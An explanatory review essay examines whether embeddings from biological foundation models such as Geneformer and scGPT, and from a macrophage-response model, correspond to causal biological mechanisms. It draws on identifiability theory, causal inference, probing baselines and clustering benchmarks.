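# Do learned embeddings of cells, tissues and patients correspond to biological mechanisms?

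## What an embedding is, and what reading it as a biological state would require

An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained machine-learning model assigns to an object, so that objects with similar data tend to receive similar lists. In biology and medicine, the object may be a single cell, a patch of stained tissue or a whole patient, and the list may hold a few dozen to a few thousand numbers. Researchers use embeddings to sort cells into types, find tissue samples that resemble each other and predict how patients will respond to treatment. Many also read a region or direction of the embedding as a biological state, such as inflammation in cells or failure in heart muscle. That reading needs more evidence than prediction does, because a model can predict well from numbers that correspond to no single thing in the body.

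Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2026) explicitly read an embedding as a biological state in *Deep Generative Model of Macrophage Immune Response for Hepato-intestinal Tumor Therapy Optimization*. They trained a model on data from 2,847 people with digestive-tract cancers and reduced each patient to 64 numbers. They focused mainly on macrophages, immune cells that biologists place on a scale between an inflammatory, tumour-fighting state (M1) and a state that suppresses the immune response (M2). The first of the 64 numbers rose with a patient's M1 score (r = 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.67 to 0.77) and fell with the M2 score (r = −0.68). The third rose with the density of tumour-killing T cells (r = 0.82). They concluded that the model had separated distinct elements of the immune system and that "there is no ambiguity as to what they represent".

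They also used the first number to study response to immunotherapy. Patients who began treatment when the model predicted a shift of more than 0.3 towards M1 over the following four weeks responded more often than other patients (42.8% against 21.4%).

The meaning of the first number is quite ambiguous. Its correlation of 0.72 with the M1 score leaves about 48% of the variation in M1 scores unexplained by a straight-line fit, since the share explained is the square of the correlation, or 0.52. Some of the remainder may be measurement noise, because any M1 score is imprecise. The rest could be anything else that the number encodes. The correlation also gives no information about cause. Zhou and colleagues trained the model partly to predict treatment response and survival, and in their data patients with a high ratio of M2 to M1 macrophages responded less often (18.4% against 31.2%). A number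 that encoded only a good prognosis would therefore also correlate with the M1 score and pick out patients who respond well.

The model's design steered it towards these axes, although Zhou and colleagues say it found them without explicit supervision. One component scores each macrophage on the M1–M2 scale and weights the cells by that score before the model computes the 64 numbers from their data. Zhou and colleagues are more careful in their list of limitations, where they ask readers to treat descriptions of mechanisms as learned statistical patterns, "not as confirmed causal pathways".

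### From measurements to vectors

Most models of this sort use one or more of three kinds of raw data. Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the RNA molecules from each gene in each cell. The result is a table with one row per cell and roughly 20,000 columns for the protein-coding genes, and most of its entries are zero. Pathologists' slides provide very large images of stained tissue, which software cuts into small square patches. Health records contain a dated sequence of codes for each patient's diagnoses, drugs, procedures and test results.

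Few of these data have labels, so developers hide part of the data and train the model to predict it from the rest. A model trained this way on a very large dataset and then reused for many other tasks is called a foundation model. For gene counts, developers hide genes or their expression levels. For tissue images, they may hide pieces of a patch, although many image models instead learn to produce matching vectors for two altered copies of the same patch. For health records, the model usually predicts the next code in the sequence.

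Two models of single cells recur in this literature. Theodoris, Xiao and colleagues (2023) introduced the first, Geneformer, in *Transfer learning enables predictions in network biology*. They assembled 29.9 million human cells, of which 27.4 million passed quality checks, and represented each cell as a ranked list of genes. To rank a gene, they divided its count by the cell's total count and then by the gene's typical (median non-zero) level across the collection. This moves genes that are highly active in nearly every cell down the list, and moves genes that usually have low activity but are active in that particular cell up.

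The list then passes through a transformer, a type of neural network in which the vector for each item repeatedly takes in information from the vectors of the other items, in proportions that the network computes and that engineers call attention weights. During training, Theodoris and colleagues hid 15% of the genes in each list, and the model had to name the gene at each hidden position. In symbols, training minimises

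L = −Σ log p(gᵢ | the visible genes),

where the sum runs over the hidden positions i and gᵢ is the gene that belongs there. The lowest possible loss comes from the true conditional probability of each gene given the visible ones. That probability depends only on which genes appear together in the training cells, and in what order.

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, describes Geneformer differently, as trained on about 30 million cells by next-token prediction, in which a model predicts each item only from the items before it. Both details are wrong for the version Kendiukhov examined, which has 316 million parameters (adjustable weights). Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions*, trained that version on about 104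 million cells, with the same 15% masking as in 2023. With masking, a gene's vector reflects the entire list, rather than only the genes ranked above it, as it would under next-token prediction. The error doesn't affect Kendiukhov's measurements, which come from the model's internal activity. It also makes only a limited difference to how embeddings should be read, since both objectives reward a model only for learning patterns of co-occurrence.

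The second model, scGPT, keeps more of the quantitative information. Kedzierska, Crawford and colleagues (2025) explain in *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models* that scGPT sorts expression values into 50 bins and represents each gene as the sum of a vector for its identity and a vector for its bin. The model predicts the bins of hidden genes in two passes. The first pass uses the visible genes and also produces a vector for the whole cell, which the second pass uses to refine the predictions. The largest version was trained on 33 million non-cancerous human cells.

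Researchers have disputed how well the models perform even this training task. Kedzierska and colleagues found that scGPT, without its cell vector, predicted roughly the average bin for every gene and did worse than a baseline that always guesses the mean. For Geneformer, predicted and true rankings had a median correlation of 0.56. Chen and colleagues responded by testing a newer Geneformer trained on only a tenth of the enlarged collection. On cells held back from training, it correctly predicted hidden genes far more often than a baseline that guesses the most common gene at each rank, and its accuracy rose with the number of genes detected in the cell. The newer model has clearly learned a good deal about which genes are expressed together, so its embeddings are worth examining. The older results apply to earlier models, which many published analyses still use.

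A transformer produces one vector per gene, but researchers need one per cell. The 2023 Geneformer averages the gene vectors, each 256 numbers long. The 2026 version adds a marker to the start of every list and uses the marker's vector, which is 1,152 numbers long in the largest model, to represent the cell. Image and record models also use averaging or a special marker to combine the pieces of a patch into one vector, the patches of a slide into another, and the codes in a record into a vector for the patient. Zhou and colleagues used separate networks to process the gene counts, the stained images and the clinical variables, and a further network to merge the results into the 64 numbers. Only half of the patients had gene counts, so for the other half the "macrophage" coordinate is computed from images and clinical variables.

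### What would make a state mechanistic

Theodoris and colleagues, who built Geneformer, wrote that it had gained a "fundamental understanding of network dynamics", meaning the network of genes that switch one another on and off. Theodoris used nearly the same words in an interview for *Current opinions on large cellular models* (2024). In their review *Single-cell foundation models* (2025), Baek, Song and Lee explain that a model must capture co-expression, the tendency of genes to be active in the same cells, to fill in masked genes during training. But genes can be co-expressed without controlling one another, so whether embeddings correspond to biological mechanisms depends on whether the models learn control as well as co-expression.

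Suppose that a protein T switches on two genes, A and B. Cells with high levels of A will then have high levels of B, and a model given A can predict B almost perfectly. But silencing A does not change B, while silencing T lowers both. Statisticians write P(B | A) for the probability of B among cells observed to have a given level of A, and P(B | do(A)) for the probability of B once someone has set A to that level. Masked training trains a model to estimate the first quantity. A coordinate that tracks the shared rise and fall of A and B helps with that estimate equally well whether T controls both genes, A controls B, or B controls A.

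A mechanistic state is a variable in a causal account of the organism, so changing it changes other variables in a specified way. The M1 state of a macrophage involves many genes, but it can still qualify, provided that pushing macrophages towards M1 has a definite effect on, say, the number of T cells that enter a tumour. If two drugs raised the M1 score by the same amount but only one drew in T cells, the score would lump together different conditions and would not be a mechanistic state, however well it correlated with outcomes. A summary of correlations only has to describe how measurements vary together in the population they came from, and it can fail when someone intervenes or the population changes.

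Agreement with textbook biology is a poor substitute for such a test. Gilpin (2025) points out in *The cell as a token* that an embedding that matches known mechanisms exactly may be accurate but useless for discovery, and that where an embedding departs from them, it is hard to tell a new finding from an error. Experiments can help because a causal reading of an embedding implies predictions about how altered cells will behave, and experiments can show that those predictions are wrong.

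### Four claims of rising strength

Researchers who say an embedding "captures" a biological state may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the next.

The weakest claim is that a property can be decoded from the embedding. To test it, researchers freeze the model and train a simple classifier, called a probe, on its vectors. Chen and colleagues did this with 159 combinations of tissue and cell type and with 78 disease labels. The largest Geneformer separated the classes best of the models they compared, and probes predicted tissue and cell type better from its vectors than from the original gene data. However, the diseases could already be decoded to some degree from the gene counts, and a probe will pick up technical differences as readily as biological ones. In the same study, cell embeddings shifted with the sequencing method, because sequencing only a cell's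 nucleus detects fewer genes.

A stronger claim is that the property lies along one stable direction, meaning a fixed weighted sum of the embedding's numbers. A single coordinate is the simplest case. The macrophage claim, that the first of the 64 numbers is the M1–M2 axis, is of this kind. For it to hold, the number should follow the M1 score in new hospitals and in each cancer type separately, and it should stay the same when other things change. A model retrained from a different random start should also contain an equivalent direction. Zhou and colleagues retrained their model in a five-fold cross-validation, but the stability they report is in its predictive accuracy, which barely changed. Accuracy can stay the same while the axes change completely, because many different sets of underlying variables can fit the same data equally well (the problem of non-identifiability).

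A property can be decoded from a model's vectors, or have a stable direction in them, without affecting the model's output. To test whether the model uses the property, researchers switch off the relevant part of the network and measure what changes, which is called ablation. Kendiukhov ablated 50 "features" in Geneformer, internal directions that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, had identified and that matched known biological processes. Switching off a feature disturbed the model's predictions for genes in the matching process more than its predictions for other genes, by a median factor of 2.36. This is causal evidence about how the model makes predictions, but it doesn't show that the features represent biological mechanisms, because a model might rely heavily on a direction that represents only co-expression.

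The strongest claim is that the embedding tracks a variable that has causal effects in the organism. Testing this requires a biological experiment. Theodoris and colleagues further trained Geneformer to tell whether heart-muscle cells came from healthy hearts or from hearts with one of two forms of cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle. They then deleted genes from the input lists of diseased cells, one at a time, and looked for deletions that moved the cell's embedding towards the region occupied by healthy cells. Two of the candidates for dilated cardiomyopathy, in which the heart enlarges and pumps weakly, were the genes GSN and PLN. The team knocked these out in laboratory-grown heart tissue with a mutation that causes the disease, and the tissue contracted more strongly.

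This is the right kind of evidence, because the experimenters changed the cells and the cells could have failed to respond. But it is thin, since two correct predictions in one engineered tissue give no success rate, and a list of genes chosen only for their correlation with the disease would also contain some that matter. The macrophage study offers less evidence on this point. In its 42 patients with biopsies before and after treatment, the ratio of M1 to M2 macrophages rose from 0.36 to 1.70, but the drugs acted on many processes at once and the treatments were not randomly assigned. The paper also describes the cohort both as a retrospective simulation on public data and as patients whose physicians had seen the model's advice, which is hard to reconcile.

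## Why data without interventions leave the mechanism undetermined

Most embeddings come from observational data, which researchers collect by measuring cells or patients as they find them, without changing one variable to see what happens to the others. Such data leave two questions open, however many cells or patients they cover, and answering one does not answer the other. The first is which directions in the embedding, if any, correspond to separate processes in the body. The second is which of those processes act on which others.

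Both are failures of identifiability. A statistical model is identifiable if no two settings of its parameters produce the same distribution of data. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, use a simulated coin as an example of a model that is not identifiable. A computer draws a number from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then reports heads if the number is at least zero and tails if it is negative. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A million tosses are enough to estimate this ratio very precisely, but no number of tosses can determine μ, because a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives the same chance of heads as a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 4.

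### The choice of axes

Factor analysis, a standard statistical method, is about the simplest way to turn measurements into an embedding. It assumes that

x = Wz + noise,

where x holds the gene levels measured in a cell, z holds a few hidden factors, and W holds the weight of each factor on each gene. Suppose that the factors are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1. The gene levels are then Gaussian too, with covariance WWᵀ plus the covariance of the noise, and apart from the means that covariance is all anyone can learn from the data. Now take any rotation matrix R, and replace z by Rz and W by WRᵀ. The product Wz stays the same, because RᵀR is the identity matrix, and the rotated factors are again independent Gaussians with variance 1. Every rotation therefore fits the data equally well.

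Suppose that z₁ is a cell's progress through division (the cell cycle) and z₂ is its response to interferon, a signal that cells release when they detect a virus. The gene MKI67 rises with z₁ and the gene ISG15 with z₂. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives two new factors:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

MKI67 is now 0.71u₁ − 0.71u₂, and ISG15 is 0.71u₁ + 0.71u₂. The two genes have the same variances as before and are still uncorrelated, so both descriptions fit the data equally well. But a dividing cell with an average interferon response (z₁ = 2, z₂ = 0) and a cell responding to a virus at an average point in the cycle (z₁ = 0, z₂ = 2) both score 1.41 on u₁. A researcher who compared u₁ with a cell-cycle score would find a correlation of 0.71 and might well name the axis "cell cycle". Similarly, Zhou and colleagues' correlation of 0.72 could come from a coordinate made of equal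 parts M1 state and some unrelated process.

Principal component analysis, which many researchers apply to single-cell data, fixes the rotation by convention, ordering the axes by how much variance they explain. This makes the axes reproducible, but a biological process need not line up with the direction of greatest variance.

In linear models, the ambiguity disappears if the factors are independent and at most one of them is Gaussian. A sum of independent variables tends to be more nearly Gaussian than the variables themselves, so an analyst can recover the factors, up to their order, sign and scale, by finding the directions in which the data are least Gaussian. This method is called independent component analysis (ICA). However, biological processes are often not independent. For example, interferon slows cell division.

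### Nonlinear models have more freedom

Neural networks allow the measurements to be almost any smooth function of the hidden factors, x = f(z), so dropping the Gaussian assumption is no longer enough to identify those factors. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998), and again in a 1999 journal article, that if f is unrestricted, there are always infinitely many sets of independent components that explain the same data.

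The argument generalises a construction that Georges Darmois published in 1952. For two genes, x₁ and x₂, each cell is assigned the percentile of its x₂ level among all cells with the same x₁ level. These percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every level of x₁, so they are independent of x₁. Together, x₁ and the percentile contain all the information in the two genes, so they qualify as the independent "components" behind the data. The same construction works starting from x₂, or from any smooth mixture of the two genes. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) describes the result as absurd, since independence alone would let any measured variable count as a hidden source.

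Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a related theorem for machine learning. A representation is disentangled if changing one underlying factor changes only one of its coordinates. They showed that for any z with two or more independent components, so that p(z) = ∏p(zᵢ), there are infinitely many one-to-one maps f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z but every component of f(z) depends on every component of z. One can build such a map by converting each component to a Gaussian variable, rotating the resulting vector, and converting back. A model that generates the data from z therefore predicts the same data as one that generates them from f(z), but a representation that is disentangled with respect to z is entangled with respect to f(z).

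The theorem covers only independent factors, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. It also concerns arbitrary data sets. Their later summary, *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), repeats that the problem remains with infinite data but says real data may have structure that leads some models to the right answer.

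Locatello and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by training more than 12,000 models on seven sets of simple images, such as coloured shapes and toy cars, whose true factors they knew. They compared six training methods, each at six strengths and with 50 random starting points. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores, and method and strength together explained 59%. The random starting point accounted for the remaining 41%. They found no reliable way to identify the good runs without the true factors, which biologists do not have.

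Geneformer and similar models have no explicit z with a specified distribution, so the theorem does not apply to them directly, but their embeddings are undetermined in a comparable way. If the next layer of a network takes weighted sums of the embedding, rotating the embedding and applying the reverse rotation to the weights leaves every prediction unchanged. The training loss is therefore the same for every rotation, though quirks of the training procedure may favour certain axes. Sparse autoencoders have the same difficulty, since their features can change from one training run to the next.

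### The direction of cause

The second gap is the one between co-expression and control, and it remains even when there are no hidden axes to choose. Suppose that researchers measure two genes, B and C, directly and without error, and that both are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. In one possible world, an unmeasured regulator H drives both with a weight of 0.8:

B = 0.8H + noise, C = 0.8H + noise.

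With H also at variance 1, the correlation between B and C is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. In another world there is no regulator, and B drives C with a weight of 0.64:

C = 0.64B + noise.

The correlation is again 0.64. Once the means and variances of two Gaussian variables are known, only their correlation can differ, so the two worlds produce exactly the same data. A third world, in which C drives B, also produces the same data.

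Suppose an experiment silences B until it sits two standard deviations below its mean. C falls by 0.64 × 2 = 1.28 if B drives C, but does not change if the regulator drives both.

| What happens in the cell | Correlation of B and C | Average C in cells found with B = −2 | Average C after someone sets B to −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden regulator drives both | 0.64 | −1.28 | 0 |
| B drives C | 0.64 | −1.28 | −1.28 |
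| C drives B | 0.64 | −1.28 | 0 |

All three worlds produce the same observational data, so a model trained on data from any of them learns the same embedding. If a researcher then lowers B in the model's input, the best possible predictor will return −1.28 for C in all three cases, and this will be wrong for the actual cell in two of them. Training on more cells would make the estimate of −1.28 more precise but would not correct the error in those two cases.

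Measuring the regulator would help, because in the first world B and C are uncorrelated among cells with the same level of H. But a regulator's activity often depends on chemical changes to a protein, which RNA sequencing does not detect, and a real cell has many candidate regulators. McCormick (2026) argues in *Position* that this is normal wherever machine learning is strongest, because those settings have very many variables that only indirectly reflect the quantities of interest. Many incompatible mechanisms then imply essentially the same relationships in the data, so neither accurate prediction nor a coherent explanation is enough to show that a proposed mechanism is the right one.

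### What can restore identifiability

Theorists have proved that several kinds of extra assumptions or data can narrow down the possible mechanisms. The theorems are sound, but it is hard to know whether their conditions hold in a cell.

Some of the conditions concern structure alone. Hyvärinen and colleagues review a method for finding the direction of cause in linear systems with non-Gaussian noise. If B drives C, the part of C that B does not explain is independent of B. Regressing B on C instead leaves a remainder that is uncorrelated with C but not independent of it, so only one direction fits. In its basic form, the method assumes no feedback loops and no unmeasured common causes. Gene regulation is full of feedback loops, and an unmeasured common cause is what makes the B and C example hard.

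For the choice of axes, Zheng and colleagues prove in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) that nonlinear ICA becomes identifiable, up to the order of the components and a separate transformation of each, if the links between factors and measurements are sparse in a particular way. Roughly, each factor must be the only influence that some group of measurements shares. An interferon factor would need a group of genes that share no other influence, but every gene's count also depends on how many RNA molecules the sequencer captures from the cell. *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023) also acknowledges practical limits to the sparsity assumption.

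Data from several environments can replace some of these assumptions. An environment may be a time period, a group of patients or an experimental condition, and the theorems require the hidden factors to have different distributions in different environments. Write g for the function that recovers the factors from the measurements, and pₑ for the distribution in environment e. If the factors are independent within each environment,

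log pₑ(x) = Σ log pₑ,ᵢ(gᵢ(x)) + log |det J(x)|,

where J is the matrix of derivatives of g. The last term describes how the measurement process stretches and squeezes the space of factors. It is the same in every environment, so it cancels when one subtracts the equation for a reference environment. What is left is a set of constraints on the individual factors, one for each additional environment. With more environments than factors, and with enough variety among them, the constraints determine the factors up to their order and a transformation of each. In the simplest models the transformation can lose the sign, so that the analyst learns how far a cell is from average in its interferon response but not in which direction.

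Hyvärinen and colleagues suggest that the identity of the patient could serve as the environment in biomedical data, and *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) lists experimental conditions among the options. The last term cancels only if the measurement process, g, is the same in every environment. Two hospitals with different scanners or staining methods differ in g as well as in their patients, so the term does not cancel. Nobody can check whether g is the same from the measurements alone, since a change in the tissue and a change in the scanner both change x.

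Interventions give the strongest guarantees. Ahuja, Mahajan and Wang (2022), in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, consider perfect interventions, which fix a hidden variable at a chosen value regardless of its usual causes. Data from such interventions identify the hidden variables up to order and scale, with no assumptions about their distributions or how they depend on one another. With imperfect interventions, each estimated variable may still be a mixture of a few true ones.

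In *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023), von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that an experimenter can recover two hidden variables, and the arrow between them, without knowing which variable each intervention hit. Barring special coincidences, data from the undisturbed system and from one perfect intervention on each variable are enough to recover the variables up to order and a transformation of each.

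The number of interventions needed grows with the number of hidden variables. According to *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* (2024), earlier theorems require one intervention per hidden variable if the measurements are linear mixtures of the variables or if the variables form a linear Gaussian system, and two per variable otherwise. *Causal Component Analysis* (2023) reports that when the measurement process is nonlinear, d − 1 interventions on single variables are never enough to separate all d hidden variables. An embedding with 64 causal coordinates would therefore need at least 64 such interventions, each acting on a different coordinate.

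Biologists can silence thousands of genes one at a time and sequence the resulting cells, so they can perform enough interventions. But a gene is not a hidden variable of the model. Silencing one gene may affect several processes at once, and a researcher would already have to know what the processes are to confirm that it affected only one. Silencing is also often partial, which makes the intervention imperfect. In *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions* (2023), Zhang and colleagues prove results for interventions that change how a variable responds to its causes without removing its dependence on them, and they test their method on genetic data. They concede that it may be impossible to intervene on every hidden variable, and that assuming one target per intervention can be "overly optimistic in many applications".

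Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?*, address the first of these concessions. They divide the hidden variables into d that respond to perturbations and a remainder that never changes. Their theorem identifies the responsive variables up to order and scale, but the unresponsive ones only as a block, so the axes inside that block remain arbitrary. It assumes linear Gaussian relations among the hidden variables and needs at least 2d perturbations with sufficiently different effects. A widely used data set has about 284 perturbations, enough for at most 142 responsive variables. For each responsive variable, some perturbation must also stop the other variables from influencing it. The theorem further requires the unresponsive part of the embedding to match exactly between perturbed and unperturbed cells, but sequencing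 destroys the cell, so no experiment can supply the same cell in both conditions.

Another approach uses perturbations that each affect only a few mechanisms. Suppose a drug raises the interferon response by one unit and does nothing else. The change is (0, 1) on the original axes and (0.71, 0.71) on the axes turned by 45 degrees. An analyst who prefers the axes on which each perturbation changes the fewest coordinates will choose the original ones. With enough varied perturbations, this preference can determine the axes up to order and scale. Jiang and colleagues class the work of Lachapelle and of Lopez, who developed the idea, among results that hold only if every hidden causal variable changes in some environment.

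The preference can also mislead. If the drug is interferon, it slows division and raises the interferon response, so the change is something like (−1, 1). This changes two of the original coordinates but only one of the rotated ones, so a method without causal arrows between its variables would choose the mixed axis. A method with arrows can treat the slower division as a consequence of the interferon response and count a single change. It then has to get the arrows right, which researchers attempt to do when they fit causal models to cell data.

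Even a fully identified model can be wrong about interventions. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) gives a two-variable example in which the data meet the conditions of an identifiability theorem, which determines the model up to the order and scale of its variables, yet the model does not correctly describe the actions that produced the data. Ruling out such cases requires further assumptions about what the actions do.

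### Uses that do not need identified axes

Many everyday uses of an embedding do not require it to be identifiable. Rotation leaves the distance between any two cells unchanged, so it does not affect a search for similar cells or a clustering based on distance. It does not affect a linear probe's predictions either, since the probe's weights can rotate along with the embedding. Hyvärinen and colleagues similarly note that when thousands of measurements are reduced to a few, the subspace that contains the signal can be well defined even if the axes within it are arbitrary. A hospital does not need to know what each coordinate represents to find past patients who resemble a new one, or to predict which patients will return within a month.

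The nonlinear freedom is more troublesome because it changes distances. A smooth one-to-one distortion of the embedding keeps all the information, so a sufficiently flexible classifier can still predict as well as before, but two cells that were neighbours in one version may be far apart in another. Clusters are therefore less secure than predictions. Locatello and colleagues compared accuracy after training on 100 examples with accuracy after 10,000, and found that better disentangled representations did not reliably reduce the number of examples needed. This suggests that prediction gains little from better axes, but the evidence is weak because few of their models were well disentangled.

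The reply fails once someone interprets a single coordinate. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that using one component as a biomarker, a measurable sign of a disease or of a patient's likely response, clearly requires identifiability. Zhou and colleagues used their first coordinate this way when they sorted patients by its predicted shift. Their rule may still work as a prediction for similar patients, but the first coordinate need not mean the same thing in a retrained model. The reply also fails for choosing a gene to silence or a pathway to block, because the effect of that intervention depends on the causal arrows, and identical embeddings are compatible with different arrows.

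### From the model to the world

Philosophers of science have approached the same problem by asking when analyzing a model supports a conclusion about its subject. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, begin with traditional models in which every part stands for something. Their example is a linear model that predicts a Portuguese student's mathematics grade from the student's grade in Portuguese. Its slope of 0.77 is the strength of the association between the two grades. They call this model "elementwise representational". When they fit a neural network to all the available information about the students, the squared error falls from 16.0 to 8.9, but no individual weight in the network stands for anything about students. They argue that neural networks generally represent their subject only as a whole.

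Researchers can still use such a model to answer questions that the best possible predictor could answer. For squared error, the best predictor gives the average outcome for each set of inputs, so they can use a good model to estimate, with a margin of error, how average mathematics grades vary with grades in Portuguese. But this estimate only describes an association. To learn whether tutoring in Portuguese would raise mathematics grades, researchers need data from interventions or strong assumptions that the data cannot test. If the data include all the common causes, such as the regulator H above, a predictive model can help to estimate a causal effect, but the causal knowledge comes from outside the model.

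Calling the first of 64 numbers "the M1–M2 axis" treats the embedding as elementwise representational, meaning that each number represents something on its own. Freiesleben and colleagues consider the analysis of single elements "a hopeless enterprise" in models that were not built for it. They cite a unit in an image network that responds to cat heads, car bodies and bees, and studies in which altering a unit did not have the effect that its supposed meaning implied. Their verdict is too sweeping, because the theorems above describe conditions under which single coordinates do correspond to single variables, but nobody has shown that those conditions hold for an ordinary embedding. They also restrict their positive account to models trained to predict a labelled outcome, and say that models trained without labels have no equivalent of the best possible predictor to reason from.

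Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to its subject, limits understanding more than the model's opacity does. She compares a neural network that recognises melanoma in photographs with Deep Patient, which turns health records into an embedding and predicts future diseases from it. The two are equally opaque, but dermatologists already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is connected with cancer, so the melanoma network can help a doctor understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy. Deep Patient has less evidence of this kind to support it. It predicted uncomplicated diabetes poorly, and its developers suspected this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test reveals little about the patient. Sullivan infers that the model partly tracks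 doctors' decisions to order tests.

Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, replies that Sullivan credits these models with too much explanatory power. Jensen argues that they are phenomenological models, which describe regularities and have solid empirical support, but that people don't know the causal mechanisms behind those regularities. Jensen calls this "mechanism uncertainty". The B and C example supports Jensen's description, because the correlation of 0.64 is beyond doubt and more observational evidence for it would still leave the three mechanisms equally possible. Sullivan's account can accommodate the example only if the evidence for the link includes experiments that distinguish the mechanisms. She mentions clinical trials as one way to reduce link uncertainty, but she also mentions additional statistical models, which would not help here.

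Examining the model's internals would not identify the biological mechanism either. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, stress that interpretability research is about "the *model*, not the *world*". They cite work on networks that predicted the paths of planets accurately without learning Newton's laws. Even a perfect account of such a network's internals would not describe gravity.

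Naming the parts of an embedding is also difficult, a problem that *Automated Discoveries, Understanding, and Semantic Opacity* calls "semantic opacity". To translate the output of a model trained without labels into scientific terms, researchers often have to rely on theories about the subject the model is supposed to help explain. For example, biologists recognise an M1–M2 coordinate by comparing it with existing M1 and M2 scores. If macrophages vary along several axes that those scores conflate, interpreting the embedding by its close match with the scores would repeat the mistake.

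## What probes and clusters reveal in embeddings of cells and patients

To test whether they can decode a property from an embedding, researchers usually train a linear probe on the frozen model's output. Write h for a cell's embedding and y for its label, say 1 if the donor had heart failure and 0 if not. The probe computes

p(y = 1 | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))),

where w holds one weight for each number in the embedding and b is a constant. Researchers adjust w and b until the predictions fit the labels of some of the cells as closely as possible, then measure the probe's accuracy on the remaining cells.

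The probe can only compute a weighted sum of the embedding's values, so a high score means that the classes differ along one direction, w. Researchers can attach a probe to any layer of a network. *Identifying Biological Priors and Structure in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, for example, uses probes to find where biological concepts appear in Geneformer and UCE, another cell model. Clustering is a related test in which an algorithm groups cells whose embeddings lie close together. The researcher uses labels only afterward, to check whether the groups match known cell types.

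### What to compare a probe's score with

An accuracy of 90% means little on its own. The most basic comparison is with the same probe trained on the original data. A model computes a cell's embedding from its gene counts x, so the embedding cannot hold more information about the label than the counts do. In the notation of information theory,

I(y; h) ≤ I(y; x),

where I is the mutual information between two variables. If the probe does better on the embedding than on the counts, the model has rearranged the information so that a weighted sum can reach it. That can be very useful, but principal component analysis (PCA) also rearranges the counts, at almost no cost, so it belongs in the comparison too.

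Another baseline is an untrained copy of the model with random weights. A random network keeps most of the information in its input, so a probe often succeeds on its embeddings too. Only the improvement over the untrained copy is evidence that the model learned something about the property during training.

Training a probe on random labels shows how much it can achieve by memorising. With an embedding of 512 numbers, a linear probe can perfectly fit almost any set of labels for 500 cells, even labels chosen by coin toss. Testing on new cells usually exposes this memorising, but not if the new cells resemble the old ones for irrelevant reasons. John Hewitt and Percy Liang designed "control tasks" for this problem in 2019, in work on language models. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could succeed on new sentences only by memorising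 words. They defined a probe's "selectivity" as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

In cell data, the donor has the same role as the word. Suppose a researcher has 5,000 cells from each of ten patients and ten healthy people, randomly reassigns the labels "patient" and "healthy" among the twenty people, and retrains the probe. If the probe still labels new cells from the same people correctly, it is identifying individuals, and its original score may also depend on this. Researchers can address the problem by training on some donors and testing on others, and by holding out whole hospitals if the site may have affected the data. The effective sample size is then twenty people rather than 100,000 cells.

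Even a probe that passes all these checks does not show that the model uses the property. A probe can still read the property from the untrained network, which makes no useful predictions that could depend on it.

### Sorting cells by type

Kedzierska and colleagues tested whether embeddings from Geneformer and scGPT group cells by type without further training. This matters in exploratory work, where biologists do not yet know which cell types a sample contains and so have no labels to train on. The study used three baselines: the simplest was a list of the 2,000 genes whose activity varied most, and the others were scVI, a much smaller neural network, and Harmony, which adjusts principal components to bring together cells from different experiments. Two of the five data sets covered blood, and the other three covered the pancreas, immune cells from several tissues, and many organs.

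The clustering score averaged three measures. One was the silhouette, which for a single cell is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is its average distance to cells of its own type and b is its average distance to cells of the nearest other type. The other two measured how well an algorithm's clusters agreed with the known types. Across the data sets as a whole, the variable genes beat both foundation models on every measure. scGPT beat all the baselines on one set of about 12,000 blood cells, but scVI and Harmony both had higher average scores on the other four.

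All three trained versions of scGPT had higher median scores than an untrained one. But the version trained on 33 million cells from many tissues did slightly worse than the version trained on 10.3 million blood and bone-marrow cells, even on data from other tissues.

Kedzierska and colleagues also checked whether the embeddings mixed cells from different batches, which are groups of samples processed separately. In pancreas data from five sources, Geneformer's clusters mainly followed the batch, and its embeddings retained little visible information about cell type. In all five data sets, batch explained a larger share of the variance in Geneformer's embeddings than in the original data, so the model had made technical differences more prominent. scGPT mixed batches better than scVI and Harmony in two data sets, but both data sets were part of scGPT's training data.

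scVI and Harmony may have had an unfair advantage, since Kedzierska and colleagues fitted them to each data set and gave them the batch labels. But the list of variable genes had the best batch-mixing scores of all without any training or batch labels.

A broader comparison, *A unified framework enables accessible deployment and comprehensive benchmarking*, reports mostly consistent results. Without further training, the foundation models rarely beat PCA on 2,000 variable genes at clustering, ordering cells along a developmental path or analysing cells at known positions in tissue. But when the researchers supplied one labelled cell of each type, many of the models beat raw gene expression, which suggests that they reduce noise enough for one example to represent its type. This is an advantage for studying rare cell types.

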